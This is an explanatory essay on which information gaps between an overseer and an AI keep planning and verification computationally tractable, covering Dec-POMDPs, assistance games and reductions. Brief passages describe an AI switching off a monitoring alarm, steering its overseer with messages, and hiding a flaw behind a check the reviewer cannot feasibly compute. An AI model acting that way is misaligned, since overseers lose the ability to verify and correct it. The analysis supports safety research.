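# Which information asymmetries between an overseer and an AI keep oversight computationally tractable

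## The problem, the models and the complexity classes

Oversight of an AI system means directing it, correcting it and checking its work. The overseer, whether a person or an institution, knows different things from the AI. Computer scientists have long studied such situations under names such as decentralized control, games with hidden information and interactive proofs. Much of what they proved concerns how the time and memory needed to reach a good decision grow with the size of the problem. Some information gaps keep these requirements modest, others raise them beyond the capacity of any computer, and a few make the problem unsolvable by any algorithm.

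Suppose a manager at an online shop must approve a change an AI has made to the payment system. When a card charge appears to fail, the new code waits and tries again. This saves some sales, but if the first charge went through, the customer pays twice.

The manager knows how much she minds a double charge compared with a lost sale, and the AI does not. A parameter θ in the reward represents these private preferences. Each side may also have private world knowledge. The AI has read a year of logs and knows that one bank often confirms charges a minute late, while the manager may know that the shop's contract with that bank ends in March. Finally, the AI has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation it might meet, including situations that the change does not touch. The AI has a private plan if the manager cannot tell what this policy would do, such as whether the AI would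 report a monitoring alarm that blocks the release or switch it off. She could in principle state her preferences, and the AI could hand over the logs. A plan is harder to disclose because it assigns an action to every possible history, and there may be too many histories to list.

The manager and the AI face two computational tasks. Joint planning means computing the pair of policies, one for each of them, that maximizes their shared reward. These policies determine, for example, when the AI should stop and ask about double charges and when the manager should step in unasked. Verification means deciding, with only the overseer's limited computation, whether an AI's claim or policy has a stated property. The two tasks can require different amounts of computation. If the AI reports a sequence of events that leads to a double charge, the manager can replay it in a minute, however long the AI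 searched for it. But she has nothing to replay if the AI reports that no such sequence exists. Similarly, an AI that has computed an excellent joint plan may have no short way to convince her of its quality.

### From one decision-maker to two

The simplest model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, a single decision-maker sees the whole state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, Pr, R, T⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, Pr the table of transition probabilities, R the reward function and T the horizon, or number of steps.

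In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker does not see the state directly. The tuple becomes ⟨S, A, Pr, R, Ω, O, T⟩, where Ω is a set of observations and O gives the probability of each observation after each move. Since one observation may not reveal the state, the decision-maker has reason to remember earlier ones, and a policy maps sequences of observations to actions. An MDP is a POMDP whose observations always reveal the state.

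With two decision-makers, the model becomes a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it as ⟨S, A₁, A₂, Pr, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩, together with a threshold for the reward. Each side has its own actions and observations, but the transitions and the single reward R depend on both sides' actions. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own coordinates but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails. The robots can still learn about each other without exchanging messages. For example, if a square has room for only one robot, the robot standing there knows that the other is elsewhere.

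Two of the hidden items in the payment case can be modelled in a Dec-POMDP as parts of the state. The parameter θ never changes and only the manager observes it, while only the AI observes the bank's delay. If θ is the only part of the state that one side cannot see, the model is an assistance game. The private plan cannot be modelled in a Dec-POMDP, because Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the decision-makers share information fully while they plan and lose that ability only once they act. Each side therefore starts the task knowing the other's policy, which rules out a manager who is unsure what the AI will do.

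One way to model the overseer's doubt is the partially observable stochastic game, ⟨S, A₁, A₂, Pr, R₁, R₂, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩, which differs from the Dec-POMDP only in giving each side its own reward. When the two sides share a reward, neither can raise it by misleading the other. If their rewards differ, there may be no pair of policies that is best for both, and the AI may use its messages to steer the overseer. Theorists then look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing its policy alone, or for a policy that guarantees the overseer a certain reward whatever the AI does.

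### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems with yes-or-no answers, so a planning problem is stated as a yes-or-no question: is there a policy whose expected reward is at least K? Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who has the best policy can compare its expected reward with K.

A problem is "tractable" here if it is in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. One example is deciding whether a road network connects two towns. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850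 pairs. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and any amount of time. One example comes from Hex, a board game in which each side tries to link two opposite edges. The problem is to decide, for a half-played game on a board of any size, whether the player whose turn it is can force a win. A computer can explore one line of play, erase it and reuse the memory for the next, so it needs little memory even if it runs for a very long time. EXP is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a program stops within t steps. If t has thirty digits, the question fits on one line, but running the program could take nearly 10³⁰ steps.

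NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. It contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. The standard example, which Bernstein and colleagues use in their proof, is a tiling puzzle. The input is a list of tile types, rules for which tiles may lie side by side, and the width of a square board. The problem is to decide whether the board can be filled without breaking the rules. If the width has thirty digits, the board has about 10⁶⁰ squares. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input. The classic example is deciding whether a program ever stops, with no limit on the number of steps.

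Theorists compare problems using reductions. Problem A reduces to problem B if a fast procedure turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so that a fast method for B would also solve A. A problem is hard for a class if everything in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. (For completeness in P, the procedure must run in logarithmic memory, because allowing any polynomial-time procedure would make almost every problem in P complete.) For example, any MDP is already a POMDP, and adding a second party with one action and nothing to observe turns any POMDP into a Dec-POMDP. The general problem with two parties is therefore at least as hard as the problem with one.

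### Counting policies, and why the count is not enough

Suppose the manager and the AI each receive one of two signals after every step and choose between two actions, for five steps. A policy has one decision point at the first step, because no signal has arrived yet, and two at the second, one for each signal. The next three steps add four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31. Each side therefore has 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion, and there are 2⁶² pairs of policies. A computer that scored a billion pairs a second would need about 146 years to try them all. With a sixth step, there would be 2¹²⁶ pairs. In general, with |Ω| ≥ 2 possible observations, |A| actions and T steps, a policy has (|Ω|^T − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) decision points, and the number of policies is |A| raised to that power.

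A problem can be tractable even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. An MDP with ten states, two actions and five steps has 2⁵⁰ policies that depend on state and time, but dynamic programming finds the best one with about a hundred evaluations. It computes the best action and its value in each state at the last step, uses those values to do the same for the step before, and continues back to the start. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning in MDPs is complete for P, whether the horizon is finite or infinite. Planning in MDPs is therefore tractable, though it probably gains little from massive parallel computing.

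They also showed that hiding part of the state makes the finite-horizon problem PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can decide whether a good policy exists without writing the policy down. It tries an action, supposes one of the possible observations, tries an action there, and continues to the last step, then erases that branch and begins the next. It stores only one branch at a time, no longer than the horizon, but the number of branches grows exponentially, and so does the running time.

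The problem changes if the policy must be short enough for someone to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) studies POMDPs restricted to such policies. Computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE whose typical question is whether more than half of the possible runs of a random process succeed. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, which amounts to guessing a policy and using a PP solver to score it. Even if the AI gives the manager its whole plan on a page she can read, and she has an exact model of the payment system, she may not have enough computing power to work out how well the plan will do on average.

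### Horizon and description

The horizon can determine whether a planning problem is solvable at all. Bernstein and colleagues' upper bounds require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states, and they left tight upper bounds for arbitrary finite horizons open. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that if the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the decision-maker has only probabilistic information about the state, as in a POMDP, no algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently good policy exists.

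Their theorem also covers discounted rewards, where each step counts for less than the one before, but in that case an algorithm can still approximate the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for nine tenths of the previous one, everything after the hundredth step adds less than 0.0003 to the total. An algorithm that considers only the first hundred steps therefore comes within 0.0003 of the optimum. However, no algorithm can always determine whether the exact optimum meets the threshold. Without discounting, distant steps can count as much as early ones, so stopping early no longer guarantees a good approximation.

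A problem's complexity also depends on how it is described, because running time is measured against the length of the input. A payment system with forty on-off settings has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. A full table of its transitions needs at least that many entries, but a short program might describe the same system. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table can therefore take time exponential in the length of the program. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) analysed many variants that differ in what the controller observes, how compact the description is and which policies are admissible. They proved that when the description is very compact, the optimal policy cannot be found in polynomial time. Real software is written as programs rather than tables, so an algorithm that is polynomial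 in the number of states may still be too slow for an overseer to use.

### Which lower bounds rest on conjecture

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXP, and EXP in NEXP. Any two adjacent classes might be equal. P provably differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, but nobody has proved that it differs from NP or even from PSPACE. So a proof that a planning problem is EXP-hard or NEXP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, while a proof that it is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard rules one out only if P differs from that class.

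| Planning problem | Complexity | What excludes a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Nothing: such algorithms exist |
| POMDP, horizon below the number of states | PSPACE-complete | The conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE |
| Dec-POMDP, same limit on the horizon | NEXP-complete | The theorem that P ≠ NEXP |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Undecidability: no algorithm of any speed exists |

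The table is still correct after AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reviews highlights of the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which shows that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than the standard methods do. This adds to the list of NP-hard problems but doesn't show that any of them is slow to solve. Another result, L = BPL, establishes that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory. Neither result separates or merges any of the classes in the table.

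Later that month, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), followed by one from Anthropic. ETH held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm, as Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes time of roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), which is less than 2^(cn) for any such c once n is large enough. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed ETH now rest on a false premise, though Fortnow points out that the bounds themselves may still be true. Many claims that a problem needs quasi-polynomial time, meaning something like n^(log n), depend on ETH, but the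 results in the table do not. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial, and it gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman.

On November 23 both companies proved that VP differs from VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, then raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96 percent, after the refutation of ETH had lowered it to 95. In December Fortnow advised readers not to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson's feeling that one "is not far".

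A proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because NP lies inside PSPACE, so the hardness of POMDPs in the table would no longer depend on a conjecture. If instead P = NP, the bound for Dec-POMDPs would still hold, and POMDPs would not necessarily become easy. Basu and Sabin note that a proof of P = NP need not provide a fast method that is usable in practice.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

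All these lower bounds concern the worst case. Because Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some of them, but the theorem does not establish how often these hard instances occur or whether any real payment system is among them. Goldman and Zilberstein identify families of Dec-POMDPs whose complexity ranges from NEXP to P. At the easy end, each party sees its own part of the world completely, its actions affect only that part, and the total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. The problem then splits into separate MDPs that can be solved independently. The AI and the manager would be in this position if the AI handled retries, the manager handled refunds, and neither affected the other's work or its value to the shop.

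The same caution applies to theorems about faster algorithms. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer will ever hold a larger input.

Worst cases deserve more weight when the AI chooses what the overseer has to check. Engineers who write payment code for their own use have no reason to hide a tiling puzzle in it, but an AI trying to get a flaw past review would. It could in principle write code whose safety depends on a question the manager cannot feasibly answer.

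## Planning theorems: only the human's preferences are private

Suppose the manager and the AI have read the same logs, code and contracts, and each sees all of the other's actions. The manager's only private information is her preferences, θ, which the AI can learn about only by watching her. The difficulty of the AI's problem depends on whether she acts from fixed habits or chooses her actions partly to inform the AI.

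### A human with fixed habits

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies an assistant helping a human whose habits are fixed. In its hidden-goal MDP, the two take turns acting, and the human has a goal that stays the same throughout and that the assistant cannot see. The model is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, where S is the set of states, G the set of goals, A and A′ the actions of the human and the assistant, and I_S and I_G the starting distributions over states and goals. The transitions T and rewards R may depend on the goal. The human's policy π gives a distribution over her actions for each state and goal. The assistant knows π, which need not be sensible. In one example, a person walks through a building while the assistant opens doors, saving her effort if it guesses correctly where she is going.

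For the assistant, this is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, but Fern and Tadepalli proved that it is as hard as POMDPs in general. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if the environment is deterministic. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues state the same result in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). The same problem is only NP-complete for an ordinary POMDP with deterministic dynamics, so the extra difficulty comes from the human's random behaviour.

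The proof encodes statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The human secretly picks one of the bracketed clauses as her goal. She sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin, the assistant sets each "there is" variable, and the assistant earns 1 if her clause is true. If the whole statement is true, the assistant can satisfy every clause however the coins land, so its expected reward is 1. The example is false because the assistant can satisfy only one of the two clauses when the coin makes x₁ false, which reduces its expected reward to 3/4. Deciding whether the assistant can achieve an expected reward of 1 is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the statement is true.

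Fern and Tadepalli call these instances "quite pathological", because the assistant learns almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge. They then studied competent people who accept useful help. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant offers to help with one action before the human moves, for example by opening a door. If that action suits her goal, she takes it and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer without penalty and does something else that suits her goal. An assistant that knew the goal would receive 1 at every step, so an assistant's regret, its shortfall from that total, is the number of offers she turns down.

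| Model | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP, deterministic environment | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, random environment | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, deterministic environment, at most k suitable actions per state and goal (k ≥ 2, constant) | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, deterministic environment, one suitable action per state and goal | Worst-case regret | Polynomial time |

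With at most k suitable actions, the assistant's whole policy fits in a tree with at most m|G|^(1 + log₂ k) nodes, where m is the horizon. That is short enough to write down and check, so the problem is in NP. With one suitable action, each goal has a single path from the start, and the paths form a tree. Counting from the leaves upward gives the smallest possible worst-case regret. Each leaf gets 0, and each branching point gets the highest count among its children, plus 1 if two of them tie for highest.

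### A simple assistant makes few mistakes

The PSPACE results concern the best possible policy, but in helper-action MDPs a simple policy comes close to it. The assistant keeps a list C of the goals that fit everything it has seen. For each action a, it computes w(a), the total prior probability of the goals in C that a suits. It offers help with the action that has the largest w(a), without looking further ahead.

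Each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the list, w(C). Suppose the assistant offers a, and the human rejects it and does a* instead. She would have accepted a if it suited her goal, so every goal that a suits drops off the list, leaving a total probability of at most w(C) − w(a). a* must also suit every remaining goal, so their total is at most w(a*), which is no more than w(a) because the assistant chose the action with the largest sum. If w(a) is at least half of w(C), the first bound is at most half of w(C). Otherwise, the second bound, w(a*), is less than half.

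After n rejections, the list weighs at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves it, so its prior probability p(g) is also at most 2⁻ⁿ, which means that n ≤ log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging over goals gives

expected regret ≤ Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)) = H(p),

the entropy of the goal distribution, which is at most log₂|G|. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the human rejects at most ten offers, whether the episode lasts fifty steps or fifty thousand. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely and still make at most log₂|G| mistakes. No assistant can do much better in general: Fern and Tadepalli describe a game where every assistant has an expected regret of at least half of log₂|G|.

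This is compatible with PSPACE-hardness because the hard instances depend on very small differences in reward. In the proof for helper-action MDPs, the human accepts every offer except perhaps the last, and it is hard to decide whether the assistant can avoid even a small chance of that one rejection.

The argument depends on a careful human. If the manager approves a retry rule that she would dislike on reflection, her true preference drops off the list permanently, and the bound no longer holds.

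### A human who plans jointly with the AI

A human with fixed habits does not choose her actions to teach the AI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models her as a second decision-maker. In this game, now usually called an assistance game, the human and the AI both see the state s and each other's actions, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R the AI's. Only the human sees the reward parameter θ, though both know its prior distribution. The task is to find the best pair of policies, and the human's policy may include actions chosen mainly to convey θ.

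In one example, a workshop makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items of her choice. The robot watches, then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. If θ = 0.49 and she cares only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, so it makes ninety, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes fifty of each, worth 50. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

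An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, which suggests a complexity as high as NEXP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by rewriting it as a problem for one decision-maker, a hypothetical coordinator who sees the state and all actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a list of the action to take for each possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action, rules out every θ listed with a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

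For example, let θ have ten equally likely values. Under the rule, the manager might approve if θ is from 1 to 4, comment if it is from 5 to 7, and block the release otherwise. If she comments, the coordinator assigns probability 1/3 each to 5, 6 and 7. The next state adds no information about θ, because the transitions depend only on the current state and the two actions.

The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP. Its underlying state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| such states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track what each side has privately observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Here the human's private information is a single value that never changes. (The same construction applies to other patterns of shared information, at a cost that depends on what remains private.)

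No actual coordinator is needed. Its calculations use only what both sides can see, so each side can do them separately and get the same result. It also follows that the AI doesn't need to remember the whole history. The current state and the AI's belief about θ (the probability it gives to each value) are a sufficient statistic, so some optimal pair of policies uses nothing else from the past.

### Too many decision rules

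The new POMDP has few states but very many actions. A decision rule picks one of |A_H| human actions for each of |Θ| goals, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. With five human actions and ten goals, the coordinator chooses at every step among 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules, each paired with every possible AI action.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor. Their method works backwards from the last step, like dynamic programming for an MDP, but it evaluates conditional plans for the AI. A plan σ consists of the AI's next action a_R and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward from following σ when the state is s and the human's parameter is θ. For a fixed plan, the human can work out her best action:

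α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′, and γ is the discount factor.

The maximum is now taken inside the formula, separately for each θ. This is valid because what the human would do if θ were 3 has no effect on her reward when θ is 7, once the AI's plan is fixed. The ten goals therefore require 10 × 5 = 50 evaluations for each plan and state, instead of a search through 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the update still finds an optimal policy and that it cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of order |A_H|^|Θ|. In their experiments, problems that had exhausted the computer's memory became solvable in under a second.

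The update relies on three assumptions about the human. She must know θ and the state. She must foresee how the AI will respond to each of her actions, since the value of an action depends on the AI's follow-up plan. She must also choose according to these values in a way that the AI can model, but she need not be perfectly rational. The maximum can be replaced with an average over a distribution in which better actions are more likely, such as one proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is an action's value and β measures how reliably she picks the best one.

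The AI still has an enormous number of possible plans. If each side has five actions, there are 5 one-step plans, 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 two-step plans and about 4.7 × 10²¹ three-step plans. The algorithm discards plans that are never best, but there is no guarantee that few will remain.

### Choosing pairs of actions in a single round

Finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard even for a single exchange, although an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the optimum. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a round in which the human sees her preference θ and acts, the AI sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human's policy assigns an action to each of N preferences, and the AI's policy assigns a response to each of the M_H human actions. If the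 AI has M_A actions, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies.

The human's half of the problem is easy. Once the AI's policy is fixed, she looks at the M_H available pairs of action and response and picks the best pair for her θ. An AI policy is therefore a set I of action pairs, one for each human action, and its value is

F(I) = Σ over θ of p(θ) · max over (a_H, a_A) in I of r(a_H, a_A; θ).

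This function is submodular, meaning that adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. For a given θ, a new pair adds the amount by which its reward exceeds the best reward already available. That amount never increases as the set grows, so its average over θ doesn't either.

Suppose the manager can press only a green or an amber button, and her dislike of double charges has six equally likely strengths. Of the AI's three settings, "retry at once" suits strengths 1 to 3, "wait a minute" suits 2 to 5, and "never retry" suits 4 to 6. A suitable setting earns 1 and any other earns 0. There are 2⁶ × 3² = 576 pairs of manager and AI policies, but only 3² = 9 AI policies.

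A greedy method first picks "wait a minute", which serves four strengths. "Retry at once" would have added strengths 1, 2 and 3 to an empty policy, but now adds only strength 1 because "wait a minute" already serves 2 and 3. "Never retry" likewise adds only strength 6. The greedy policy therefore serves five strengths, while the best policy serves all six by assigning "retry at once" to one button and "never retry" to the other.

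A more reliable method first allows fractional choices by giving each button weights over the settings that add up to 1. Each strength scores the total weight of its suitable settings across the buttons, up to a maximum of 1. A computer can maximize the sum of these scores efficiently. In the example, one solution gives each button half "retry at once" and half "never retry", for a total of 6. The method then draws a setting for each button, using the weights as probabilities. Half the time the buttons get different settings and serve six strengths. Otherwise they get the same setting and serve three, so the average is 4.5.

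In general, if the suitable settings for some θ have total weight 1 across k buttons, independent draws miss them all with probability at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is below 1/e. Similar reasoning covers smaller weights. Rewards with several levels can be written as sums of yes-or-no rewards. The expected result is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the optimum.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to T repeated rounds in which the human and the AI have to learn their policies. Preferences may change from round to round but cannot depend on earlier play. The regret is (1 − 1/e) times the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus the reward actually earned. The human runs an algorithm that computes policies for both sides, plays her own half, and changes policies only about √T times. The AI keeps a separate learner for each human action and has to discover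 its half from the rewards. Adapting to p policy changes adds about √(Tp) to the regret, so with p near √T the regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The rate improves to √T if the human and the AI agree beforehand on a codebook and a random signal string. The human can then use her actions to announce a switch and spell out the AI's new policy, so the AI does not have to rediscover it. Over 10,000 rounds, the average loss per round is on the order of 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

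If preferences can react to earlier play, low regret against the best fixed pair is impossible in some games, however much computing power the two sides have. With two human actions and at least three preferences, the regret can be T/6 or more. The human and the AI randomize separately, so an opponent who knows the history can always pick a preference that they will fail to match at least half the time.

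### Why 63 percent is the limit

Under a standard conjecture, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor better than 1 − 1/e. The proof starts from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, for any small δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections where some k sets cover every element from collections where no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + δ of the elements.

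Coverage becomes an assistance game if each element is a possible θ and each set is an action of the AI. The human has k actions that serve only as signals, and the reward is 1 if the AI's set contains θ and 0 otherwise. The AI's policy assigns one set to each signal, so it selects at most k sets, and the best expected reward equals the largest fraction of elements that k sets can cover. The two-button example is this problem with k = 2. An algorithm that guaranteed a fraction of the optimum larger than 1 − 1/e could distinguish Feige's two cases, so finding a policy pair that good is NP-hard.

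A similar argument covers learning. Suppose efficient learners had small regret relative to a fraction α of the optimum, with α above 1 − 1/e. We could then run them on a coverage game with random preferences for polynomially many rounds and compute the exact expected reward of each policy pair they produce. If k sets cover everything, then with at least constant probability one of the pairs scores above a threshold between 1 − 1/e and α. If no k sets cover more than 1 − 1/e + δ, for a suitably small δ, no pair can reach the threshold. Answering "yes" exactly when some pair scores above the threshold therefore never gives a false "yes" and finds a true one with at least constant probability.

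The class RP consists of the problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve in this one-sided way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no efficient learners can beat 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. Most complexity theorists believe that RP ≠ NP, which is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP because P = NP would imply RP = NP.

### From NEXP to PSPACE, but not to polynomial time

Treating an assistance game as a general Dec-POMDP gives only the NEXP upper bound of Bernstein and colleagues. The coordinator's version lowers this to PSPACE when the horizon is polynomial in the size of the problem. This bound holds despite the huge number of decision rules because each rule is only a list of |Θ| actions, so the branch-by-branch search used for POMDPs takes longer but needs little extra memory.

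Keeping only the preferences private does not make planning tractable, unless P = NP. The coverage game fits into a two-step assistance game, in which the human signals and the AI responds, so finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard. These results leave open whether assistance games are PSPACE-hard. Fern and Tadepalli's proof does not carry over directly, because it needs a human who moves at random while the assistant does not know her clause. A human who shared the assistant's reward and could choose her policy would use her moves to reveal the clause.

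As with the number of states, an algorithm polynomial in |Θ| may still be slow. If the manager has ten concerns, each with five possible strengths, θ has 9,765,625 possible values.

### Can the two sides agree in advance?

The coordinator's solution assumes that the human and the AI settle on a pair of policies before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both sides is "clearly infeasible in reality". In the two-button example, green can mean "retry at once" and amber "never retry", or the other way round, and either convention works for all six strengths. But if the manager follows one and the AI follows the other, they fail at all six.

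Learning can replace an agreed convention, but the guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require the human to follow a particular algorithm, with fractional weights and randomized rounding, and the AI to see the reward after every round. A manager would probably need her own software to run the algorithm, and she would have to score each outcome to give the AI its reward.

The human and the AI can sometimes work out the same convention without discussing it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) starts from how the human would act if she were alone. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

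A person working alone on the wide shape has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as if alone, and initially assigns probability b to her wanting the wide shape. When she places a block at the side, that probability rises to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises only to 1/3. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it.

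The problem disappears if each side reasons one step further. A person who wants the tall shape does slightly better by placing her block on top, because this removes the robot's doubt and makes its occasional errors less likely. A robot that expects this can conclude from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. The pair then earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

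Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning solves the full game whenever it gives every goal its own signalling actions without any loss of value. The computation takes time of order |Θ||A_H||A_R|, given the values of the joint actions when θ is known. The condition is demanding because no two goals can share a signal, so the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals.

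They also argue that a robot that looks for signals is preferable even if its model of the human is wrong, because it gives her more control over the result. In the block example she gains control, but the average reward can fall. Let b be 0.2 and suppose she acts as if alone. When she wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the robot misreads it. The average reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1.6 for a robot that takes her actions literally. If she signals, the robot that looks for signals earns 2.

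Malik and colleagues tested such mismatches in a simulated kitchen, where an AI had to infer which of four recipes a human wanted. They paired each type of simulated human with four versions of the AI, each with a different learned model of the human. Humans who chose their actions to teach the AI got the right recipe in 94 percent of runs on average if they were rational and 91 percent if they sometimes erred. Humans who acted as if alone got it in 70 and 41 percent, respectively. Changing the AI's model made less difference, with averages between 66 and 77 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from humans who did not follow their half of the joint plan.

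A pilot with twelve people compared a robot trained on the joint plan with one that treated the human as acting alone. The robot trained on the joint plan did clearly better only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly, which suggests teaching may come naturally. However, the task lasted only two steps, and the experimenters had told everyone which robot expected to be taught.

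## Planning theorems: both sides hold private information

Suppose the AI now keeps its year of logs private, and the manager still keeps private her preferences and what she knows about the bank contract. Each side must act on facts the other lacks. This is the general Dec-POMDP problem, which Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-complete for horizons smaller than the number of states. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and if EXP ≠ NEXP, as theorists generally believe, it has no exponential-time algorithm either.

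The problem is in NEXP because a nondeterministic machine can guess both policies and compute their expected reward in exponential time. The harder part of the proof reduces the tiling puzzle to a Dec-POMDP.

### A puzzle divided between two parties

Take a board that is 2¹⁰⁰ squares wide, so that it has about 10⁶⁰ squares. The reduction turns the puzzle into a game of about 400 steps. Coin tosses pick two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. The manager sees only the coordinates of the first square, and the AI sees only those of the second. Each then names a tile. They receive a reward of 0 if they meet four conditions, and −1 otherwise:

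- If the two squares are the same, the two tiles are the same.
- If the manager's square is the top left corner, her tile is the one that the puzzle requires there.
- If the AI's square is immediately to the right of hers, the rules allow the two tiles side by side.
- If the AI's square is immediately below hers, the rules allow the two tiles one above the other.

If the board has a correct tiling, both parties can follow it and always earn 0. Conversely, a pair of policies that always earns 0 must contain a correct tiling. The first condition forces both parties to use the same tiling, since either of them might receive any square, and the other three make that tiling obey the rules. So the best expected reward is 0 exactly when the board has a correct tiling.

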